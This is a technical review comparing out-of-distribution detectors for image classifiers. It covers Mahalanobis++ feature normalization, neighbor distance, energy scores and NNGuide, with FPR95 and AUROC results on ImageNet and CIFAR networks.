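Mahalanobis distance had a reputation for working very well on some networks and poorly on others. Müller and Hein start by comparing two transformers on the NINCO photographs. The raw Gaussian detector had an FPR95 of 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 and 58.2% with a SwinV2-B, although the SwinV2-B classified ImageNet more accurately.

Their explanation is that feature lengths vary far more than the model allows. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ averages

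$$\lVert \mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, and in many dimensions the actual values stay close to this average. If 1,024 features varied independently and equally around zero, for example, the length would have a standard deviation of only about 2% of its mean. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to the SwinV2-B and compared them with the real ones. The artificial lengths hardly varied within a class. The real lengths differed widely both within and between classes, and some were extreme.

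A shared matrix then fits hardly any class well. Suppose two equally large classes have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in some direction. The pooled variance is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. A member of the wide class that lies 4 units, or two standard deviations, from its mean gets a distance of 16/2.125 = 7.5. An unfamiliar input that lies 2 units, or four standard deviations, from the mean of the tight class gets only 4/2.125 = 1.9, so it looks more familiar than the member of the wide class.

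Müller and Hein measured this mismatch as the average squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance. It was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B, or a typical difference of about 50%, and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16 on which the raw detector worked well.

Length strongly affected the score in another experiment, in which Müller and Hein multiplied the features of unfamiliar images by a constant without changing their directions. When they doubled the features, the SwinV2-B's detector flagged every image. When they halved them, it accepted every image, and it continued to do so as they shrank the features all the way to zero. This can happen because familiar images also lie far from their class means. With 1,024 features, a training example's average distance is 1,024. The threshold is roughly that size, so a vector of zeros passes if any class mean is closer to the origin than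 the threshold.

### Mahalanobis++

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, normalizes every feature vector before computing the class means and the covariance matrix. It also normalizes the feature vector of each new input. The rest of the detector is unchanged.

Normalized features can't be exactly Gaussian, but they can be closer to it than raw features. Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly constant length, so giving all features the same length removes variation that the model couldn't represent. On the SwinV2-B, normalization reduced the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12, and plots of the features against a bell curve showed fewer extreme values. These plots support the explanation better than the 2022 normality test could, because they show how the fit was wrong and how it changed.

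Normalization also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. When the SwinV2-B's detector flagged 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, those images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after it. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet's standard validation set, a random 5% would include images from about 923 classes, so normalization closed about a third of the gap.

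### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested both Gaussian versions and neighbor distance on 44 publicly available networks. The table shows FPR95 for some of these networks, averaged over five OOD sets and separately for NINCO. "Raw" and "norm." refer to the Gaussian detector's features; neighbor distance always used normalized features. Networks marked with an asterisk were first trained on other, larger image collections.

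| Network | Neighbors, five sets | Raw, five sets | Norm., five sets | Neighbors, NINCO | Raw, NINCO | Norm., NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L* | 30.8% | 27.8% | 18.8% | 38.7% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| SwinV2-B* | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training* | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 67.7% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP training* | 35.6% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 35.8% |
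| EfficientNetV2-S | 45.6% | 47.3% | 40.2% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 83.7% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 65.8% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% | 61.5% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The normalized Gaussian had a lower FPR95 than neighbor distance on all 44 networks, both on NINCO and averaged over the five sets. The difference in the five-set average was only 2.5 points on the contrastive ResNet-50, the type of network on which neighbor distance had a large advantage in 2022.

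Even without normalization, the Gaussian model did better than neighbor distance with normalization on 35 of the 44 networks, and on 37 of them in the NINCO test. The 2022 ranking was therefore not typical of the networks that people now download.

Architecture doesn't explain the difference either. Sun and colleagues found that neighbor distance did far better than the Gaussian on a ViT-B/16, with FPR95 averaging 38.0% over their four sets against 63.2%. Müller and Hein tested six ViT-B/16 networks with different training. The raw Gaussian did better on three of them, and neighbor distance did better on the other three.

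The ranking was more stable across OOD sets than across networks. These are the FPR95 values for two of the pretrained networks:

| OOD set | SwinV2-B: neighbors | Raw | Norm. | ConvNeXtV2-B: neighbors | Raw | Norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 57.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| SSB-hard | 82.3% | 81.4% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Textures | 35.4% | 41.5% | 28.7% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
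| OpenImages-O | 18.5% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| iNaturalist | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Across all 44 networks, FPR95 on the near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, averaged 69.5% for neighbor distance and 52.9% for the normalized Gaussian. Far-OOD FPR95 averaged 35.1% and 23.0%, respectively. The Gaussian detector's lead was larger on the harder near-OOD images, but it still accepted more than half of them.

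### Exceptions and limits

Normalization raised the Gaussian detector's average FPR95 on three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and regularization, which already had little variation in feature length for normalization to remove. The result depends on the details of training, though. Normalization lowered FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2% on another ViT-B/16 that started from the same pretrained weights but had different final training. An operator can check whether feature lengths are a problem without any OOD data, by comparing the lengths of real training features with those of artificial ones drawn from the fitted Gaussians.

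The third exception was the ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Normalization helped it on NINCO but raised its far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%, which suggests that length carried useful information about those images.

Normalization also gave mixed results on simple artificial images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with images such as noise or a single color, and counted a test as failed when the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. Normalization cut the failures from 10 to 0 on the pretrained SwinV2-B, but only from 16 to 15 on a ConvNeXt-B without extra pretraining. On one DeiT3-B, failures rose from 14 to 15.

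A more flexible Gaussian model doesn't help if there is too little data to estimate its extra parameters. Müller and Hein also fitted a Gaussian mixture to normalized features, and it did worse than Mahalanobis++, with an average FPR95 of 56.3% compared with 34.9%.

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near-OOD inputs, takes an input's ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. Without feature normalization, the subtraction lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 53.8% to 49.2%. With normalized features, it barely changed FPR95 on NINCO (from 42.9% to 43.2%) and raised it over all five sets from 34.9% to 38.9%.

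The comparison may be somewhat unfair to neighbor distance. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000, which Sun and colleagues had chosen for a ResNet-50, and didn't tune it for the other architectures. They also developed the winning method. Better tuning might narrow the gap, which averages 14 points, but closing it would take a large improvement. A 2026 experiment by Yang and colleagues offers some independent support for the result. When they shrank the training data, a Gaussian score on normalized features lost much less accuracy than neighbor distance.

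The CIFAR results are closer. Averaged over eight CIFAR-100 networks, FPR95 was 50.9% for neighbor distance, 52.5% for the raw Gaussian and 44.1% for the normalized one. Neighbor distance had a slightly better FPR95 than the normalized Gaussian in three cases, one on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, although Müller and Hein write that their method outperforms it in every case they considered. The normalized Gaussian had a slightly better AUROC in all three. They give k = 1,000 without distinguishing between datasets. If they used it on CIFAR-100, k was twice the number of training images in a class, which may have put neighbor distance at a disadvantage.

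### How much of the 2022 advantage came from normalization

Unlike the ordinary Gaussian baseline, neighbor distance in 2022 used normalized features and didn't assume they had a Gaussian shape. Separating the effects of these two differences requires testing a Gaussian detector with normalized features on the same network. The table gives FPR95 for networks that Müller and Hein tested this way and on which the Gaussian detector without normalization did worse than neighbor distance.

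| Network | Neighbors | Raw Gaussian | Normalized Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 69.5% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 46.2% | 54.5% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, contrastive | 19.5% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, contrastive | 66.7% | 82.4% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

On the ResNet-18, neighbor distance scored 24 points higher than the Gaussian model on raw features, but less than one point higher than the Gaussian model on normalized features. Normalization closed nearly all of the gap on every network in the table and put the Gaussian model ahead on three. At least on these networks, dropping the Gaussian assumption helped little once both detectors used normalized features.

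The two explanations overlap because the varying lengths of the raw feature vectors were a large part of what made them non-Gaussian. Normalization therefore improved the Gaussian detector partly by making the features closer to Gaussian. Sun and colleagues were right that the Gaussian assumption failed, but they treated this as a reason to abandon Gaussian models, when normalizing the features fixed much of the problem.

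It is unknown how much of the 33-point ImageNet gap with ordinary training in 2022 came from normalization, because neither the 2022 nor the 2025 paper reports a normalized Gaussian on the 2022 network. In the 2025 ImageNet tests, normalization lowered the Gaussian detector's average FPR95 over the five OOD sets by at most 17.1 points on each of the 43 networks other than the contrastive ResNet-50. If the 2022 network behaved like those 43, about half of the gap or more would remain. But the 2022 network was not typical. On the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 of 2025, which had a higher classification accuracy, the raw Gaussian did better by 18 points.

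Normalization probably can't explain the 25-point gap under contrastive training, because SSD+ most likely used it too. Using clusters instead of classes may account for part of the gap. When Müller and Hein ran SSD+ on their contrastive ResNet-50, its FPR95 on NINCO was between 65.7% and 67.8%, depending on the number of clusters, compared with 59.6% for class means. Sehwag and colleagues, however, had found that clusters worked better than labels. Neighbor distance scored 65.8% in the same test, about the same as SSD+, so the large gap of 2022 didn't reappear there.

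A simpler detector helps explain why Mahalanobis++ does better than neighbor distance on modern networks. It measures the angle between an input's features and one reference direction per class, without a covariance matrix. Its FPR95 on NINCO averages 53.1% over the 44 networks, compared with 61.5% for neighbor distance and 42.9% for Mahalanobis++, and it did better than neighbor distance on every network. Replacing 1,000 neighbors with a single direction per class therefore seems to help, and rescaling by the covariance matrix seems to help about as much again. This split is approximate because the reference directions may differ from the class means that Mahalanobis++ uses.

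A neighbor search could use the covariance matrix too. It would measure the distance to each stored example $z_i$ as

$$\sqrt{(z-z_i)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-z_i)}$$

which is the same as multiplying all normalized features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then searching as usual. This would correct for unequal spread and still handle a ring or a class in two parts. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Müller and Hein tested it. Comparing it with Mahalanobis++ on the same networks would give both detectors the same normalization and the same rescaling, so any remaining difference would come from using stored examples instead of class means.

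## How the score ranks across models and data, 2022 to 2026

Neighbor distance and Gaussian models both need features from the training data. The simplest detectors use only the class scores that the network computes anyway. Maximum softmax probability is the highest class probability, and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. Energy combines all the class scores $f_c$ into one number, which is low when no class has a high score:

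$$S(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

(Some papers give energy the opposite sign.)

### Neighbor distance and energy on ImageNet in 2022

Sun and colleagues compared these scores on a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. All figures are FPR95 except those in the last row.

| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 54.99% | 55.72% | 59.77% |
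| Scenes (SUN) | 70.83% | 59.26% | 68.88% |
| Scenes (Places) | 73.99% | 64.92% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 68.00% | 53.72% | 10.90% |
| Average | 66.95% | 58.41% | 54.68% |
| Average AUROC | 81.99% | 86.17% | 84.37% |

Neighbor distance had the lowest average FPR95 only because of its result on the texture set. On the other three sets, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 60.0% for the energy score. The energy score also had the higher average AUROC. If the test had used a third collection of scenes instead of textures, the energy score would probably have done better on both measures.

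Sun and colleagues also report that neighbor distance beat the best competing method, an output-based score called ODIN, by 18 points. However, they computed neighbor distance from the features of a contrastively trained network and ran ODIN on the ordinary one.

Neighbor distance had a broader advantage on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 38.0% for energy, and its average AUROC was 1.5 points higher. It did better than energy on house numbers, textures and one collection of scenes, but worse on two others.

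### Why textures favor a feature distance

The texture images are close-ups of surfaces, such as striped or cracked ones, and usually show no complete object. A pattern can strongly activate the few features a class depends on while leaving the class's other features inactive.

Suppose a network's score for "zebra" is the sum of three features, for stripes, legs and mane. A photograph of a zebra has the values (4, 4, 4) and a piece of striped fabric has (12, 0, 0). Both get a zebra score of 12, so if their other class scores also match, their energy scores are the same. But the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.58, which puts them 0.92 apart after normalization. If the stored zebras all resemble the first vector, neighbor distance can flag the fabric.

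A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features and only 1,000 classes, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any class score. A distance between feature vectors responds to changes in all of these directions.

Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but later results are consistent with it. When Yang and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 on textures, all five feature-based scores, including neighbor distance, had an AUROC above 91%. The three scores based only on the network's outputs ranged from 78.9% to 84.9%.

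### Small datasets and large ones

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under common rules in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of the smaller datasets and used a publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They tuned detectors using unfamiliar validation images whose classes did not appear in the test. The table gives AUROC.

| Training data | OOD group | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Neighbor distance |
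|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 75.9% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

Neighbor distance ranked first among 20 post-hoc detectors on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but only 15th among 19 for the full ImageNet. On far-OOD images for ImageNet, it scored slightly higher than energy, but ASH, which prunes and rescales the features before computing energy, beat both with 95.7%.

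The drop on near-OOD images may have occurred because a thousand classes leave less space between them, so a new class is more likely to land close to a known one. But the training data, image size and network also changed between the two tests, so the number of classes may not be the main cause.

The near and far groups also mean slightly different things for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 datasets by content. For ImageNet, where that is harder, they used how difficult detectors found each dataset. We should therefore expect detectors to do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD images, but the ranking of the detectors is still informative.

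### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the type of network

Yang and colleagues compared 16 existing detectors with their own, CORE, on five networks. Three are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and two are transformers. Each faced eight OOD sets. Averaging their results for each group of sets gives these AUROC values:

| Network and training data | Near-OOD: energy | Near-OOD: neighbors | Far-OOD: energy | Far-OOD: neighbors |
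|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 77.9% | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.9% | 66.2% | 86.3% | 77.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), ImageNet | 76.1% | 41.0% | 81.3% | 47.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer), ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.9% | 85.2% | 87.1% |

Energy did better than neighbor distance on near-OOD images for all five networks. On far-OOD images, neighbor distance did better for three of the five, including one of the transformers. Neighbor distance's near-OOD result for the ResNet-50 would be worse without ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Such images are especially hard for output-based scores, and neighbor distance had an AUROC of 89.1% on them, compared with 75.0% for energy. On the other two near-OOD sets, neighbor distance averaged 54.8%.

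Neighbor distance is at a disadvantage in the ImageNet rows because its memory bank holds only about 1% of the training data. Its AUROC averages 72.7% over the five networks, which ranks 13th among the 16 existing detectors. With all the training data, the average rises to 81.1%, slightly above the energy score's 80.6%.

The size of the bank also affects which method ranks first. In the main test, CORE has the highest average, at 84.9%. With all the training data, ComboOOD, which adds a neighbor distance to a Mahalanobis distance, averages 85.8% over the five networks, compared with 85.3% for CORE. But CORE takes far less compute to run and depends less on the amount of data.

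The type of network matters for output-based scores too. ASH had an AUROC of 83.7% on the ResNet-50 but only 36.8% on the ViT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ASH's assumption that most features are near zero, which fits many convolutional networks but not transformers. The plain energy score fell much less, from 82.0% to 79.3%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in these changes. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, on four small image datasets with three training methods, and also tested a fine-tuned ViT. They sorted OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's embeddings, and used rank tests to find which of 22 scores tied for best.

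Their list includes NNGuide, which combines neighbors with energy, but not plain neighbor distance. On VGG-13, energy and the highest class score led most often for near-OOD data, and NNGuide frequently tied with them. For far-OOD data, NNGuide shared the lead with CTM, which compares features with a typical direction for each class, and fDBD, which uses distances to the boundaries between classes. On the ViT, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

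Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this difference to the shape of the features. VGG-13's class means lined up closely with the weights it uses to score each class, but the ViT's did not. The researchers trained a model to predict which detectors would work well, using only such measurements. When they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, choosing from the model's shortlist of about eight scores reduced the excess error by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best single score. This somewhat overstates the practical benefit, because the calculation uses the best score on the shortlist, and an operator wouldn't know which one that was. On 47 ImageNet models, the shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length.

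Changing only the training recipe can also change the ranking. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study in which Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s with different training recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

### Clipping extreme features

In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that capping extreme feature values lowered the FPR95 of neighbor distance on ImageNet to 26.45% and raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 93.8%. They tested this only on the contrastively trained network.

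Clipping also made the energy score much stronger on ordinary networks. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report that it lowered energy's FPR95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 57.5% to 30.8%, averaged over four common OOD sets. SCALE, a later method that rescales the features, reached 21.9% on the same sets. An output-based score on an ordinary network can therefore now do better than clipped neighbor distance did with contrastive training in 2022.

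In *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) tested neighbor distance and energy, both with clipping, on a single ResNet-50. Over four OOD sets, FPR95 was 42.4% for neighbor distance and 32.7% for energy. The 26.45% from 2022 therefore shouldn't be generalized to every ResNet-50 with clipping.

### Weighting neighbors by confidence

Park and colleagues' own method, NNGuide, multiplies an input's energy score by a measure of how close its neighbors are. If $s_i$ is the energy score of stored example i and $z_i$ its features, the score of an input x with features z is

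$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = S(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\cos(z_{(i)}, z)$$

The k neighbors are the stored examples with the largest products $s_i\cos(z_i, z)$, so a stored example with a low energy score counts for less, even if it is very similar to the input. This reduces the influence of ambiguous or corrupted training images. A high result means that the input is familiar. Park and colleagues used k = 10 and a random 1% of the training data.

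The two parts complement each other. In a hypothetical case, a network classifies cats and dogs, and every relevant stored example has an energy score of 15.

| Input | Energy score | Cosine with neighbors | Neighbor distance | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 144 |
| Fox, between the two classes | 6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 72 |
| Airplane | 14 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 84 |

Neighbor distance can't separate the fox from the cat, and the energy score ranks the airplane as more familiar than the cat. A threshold of 100 on the product of the two scores flags both the fox and the airplane.

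On four ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, the combination had a lower FPR95 than either of its parts:

| Network | Neighbor distance | Energy | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 27.8% |
| MobileNet | 74.2% | 88.7% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.5% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| RegNet | 31.3% | 24.7% | 16.5% |

Adding clipping to NNGuide on the ResNet-50 gave 19.7% over four of these sets.

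NNGuide's results were more modest in Yang and colleagues' independent test. Its average AUROC was higher than energy's on all five networks, with a mean of 83.0% against 80.6%, but its FPR95 on the ViT was worse, at 74.8% against 60.7%. Its two parts had a correlation of 0.75 on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, which means they often make the same mistakes.

Park and colleagues prove that the NNGuide score is zero or negative for an input at a normalized distance of at least 2 from every stored example. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so this guarantee applies only if the input points in exactly the opposite direction to every stored example. A standard ResNet-50 has no negative features, so its normalized vectors are never more than 1.41 apart and the guarantee never applies. NNGuide may still give distant inputs low scores, as the experiments suggest, but the proof doesn't establish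 this.

### New classes among the known ones

Neighbor distance misses a new class if the network places it next to stored examples. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated classes separated by a narrow gap. Neighbor distance scored points in the gap as familiar, while a confidence score gave them low values because they lay near the class boundary. The near-OOD results on the full ImageNet in the OpenOOD test fit this explanation, since the energy score beat neighbor distance by almost five points.

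Combining the distance score with the network's confidence helps only if that confidence is low for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues' network placed dogs among cats, and it may also have labeled many of those dogs as cats with its usual confidence. If so, no combination of the two scores would find them.

CORE is designed to catch such inputs by checking the part of the features that the predicted class's score doesn't use. On SSB-hard, a difficult near-OOD set, its AUROC with the Swin transformer was 83.1%, compared with 79.1% for energy and 72.1% for neighbor distance. With the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 67.6%, slightly below the 70.3% for energy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when a new class shares most of its structure with a known one.

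### Features that leave out what is new

A distance can only reflect differences that the network's features record. Training rewards telling the known classes apart, so the network can rely on shortcuts, such as fine patterns that happen to appear with a class. An unfamiliar image that contains the same pattern may get similar features.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on altered images reduces this problem by making shortcuts less reliable. With AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, while that of maximum softmax probability rose 1.5 points. Other alterations sometimes made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues didn't test neighbor distance.

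Features from broader training may also help. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection. The classifier detected unfamiliar images better than a fully supervised network in every comparison. These tests also used output-based scores, so it is unclear whether neighbor distance would improve as much.

Hassan and colleagues blame a later step, the averaging that a ResNet-50 does before its last layer. This step replaces each feature's 7 by 7 grid of activations with the grid's average. A grid of all 1s and a grid with one 49 and the rest zeros both become a feature value of 1, so neighbor distance can't tell them apart, although their highest values differ by a factor of 49.

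Catalyst computes a statistic of each feature's grid, such as its maximum or standard deviation. It caps these values, sums them over all features and multiplies an existing score by the total. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using the maximum lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 35.5% to 16.6%, while using the mean lowered it only to 24.9%, so the maximum added useful information that averaging had lost.

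On the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, the mean did best, with an FPR95 of 28.4% versus 29.9% for the maximum. The mean is the ordinary penultimate feature, so the improvement there didn't depend on information that averaging discards. Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst also improves neighbor distance. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images, they found only marginal gains over SCALE, probably because the two datasets' features are so similar.

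### Familiar classes flagged as strange

An unusual picture of a known class can lie far from every stored example. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding blurred, noisy and stylized images of known classes, and a newly collected version of ImageNet, to the familiar test set. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors because they tended to flag the altered images along with the new classes.

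Neighbor distance performed fairly well under a milder change. Park and colleagues replaced the familiar test images with the newly collected ImageNet-V2 images and reset the threshold to accept 95% of them. The FPR95 of neighbor distance rose by 1.3 to 3.5 points on the four networks. The FPR95 of energy rose more on three of them, including by 8.6 points on the ViT. On the ResNet-50, both scores ended up with an FPR95 of about 44.6%.

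AugMix helped with the more heavily altered images. Combined with SHE, a score that compares features with a stored pattern for each class, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%. MOS, a training method that organizes classes into groups, lost the least when the altered images were added, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

These tests use altered images, not rare ones. CIFAR's classes are all the same size and ImageNet's nearly are, so the standard benchmarks can hardly show whether a detector rejects inputs from small classes. Choosing a suitable k and keeping every example of the small classes in the memory bank can reduce such rejections, but distance alone can't show whether an isolated input is a rare member of a known class or the first example of a new one.

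### Different detectors under the name kNN

Papers use the name "kNN" for different detectors. The versions from Bergman, Bahri, Sun and their colleagues differ in whether they normalize the features and whether they average distances over neighbors. Averaging alone may change little, but removing normalization raised the FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' 2022 detector by 61 points on one network. A new method that beats an average of distances between unnormalized features therefore hasn't necessarily beaten that detector.

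Published results for neighbor distance can differ widely even when the networks seem to match. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, its average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO is 71.1% in the OpenOOD test and 54.8% in Yang and colleagues' test. Energy's averages on the same images are 75.9% and 74.9%, so a difference between the networks probably doesn't explain neighbor distance's 16-point gap. The small memory bank probably explains part of it. Yang and colleagues don't state which k they used or whether they normalized the features, and either could explain the rest.

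The gap is larger for transformers. Park and colleagues report an average AUROC of 87.6% for neighbor distance on a ViT-B/16, while Yang and colleagues' results on the same five OOD sets average 47.0%. Both used about 1% of the training data. The energy score differs by only about eight points between the two tests (89.0% and 81.3%). The networks were trained differently, which may explain some of the disagreement, and the lower figure is weak evidence that neighbor distance fails on transformers in general.

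A reader comparing results from two papers should check the normalization, k, the size of the memory bank, and whether the score averages distances. The energy score is a useful control because it has no memory bank and usually no settings to tune. If two papers report similar results for energy but different results for neighbor distance, they probably used different versions of the neighbor-distance detector.
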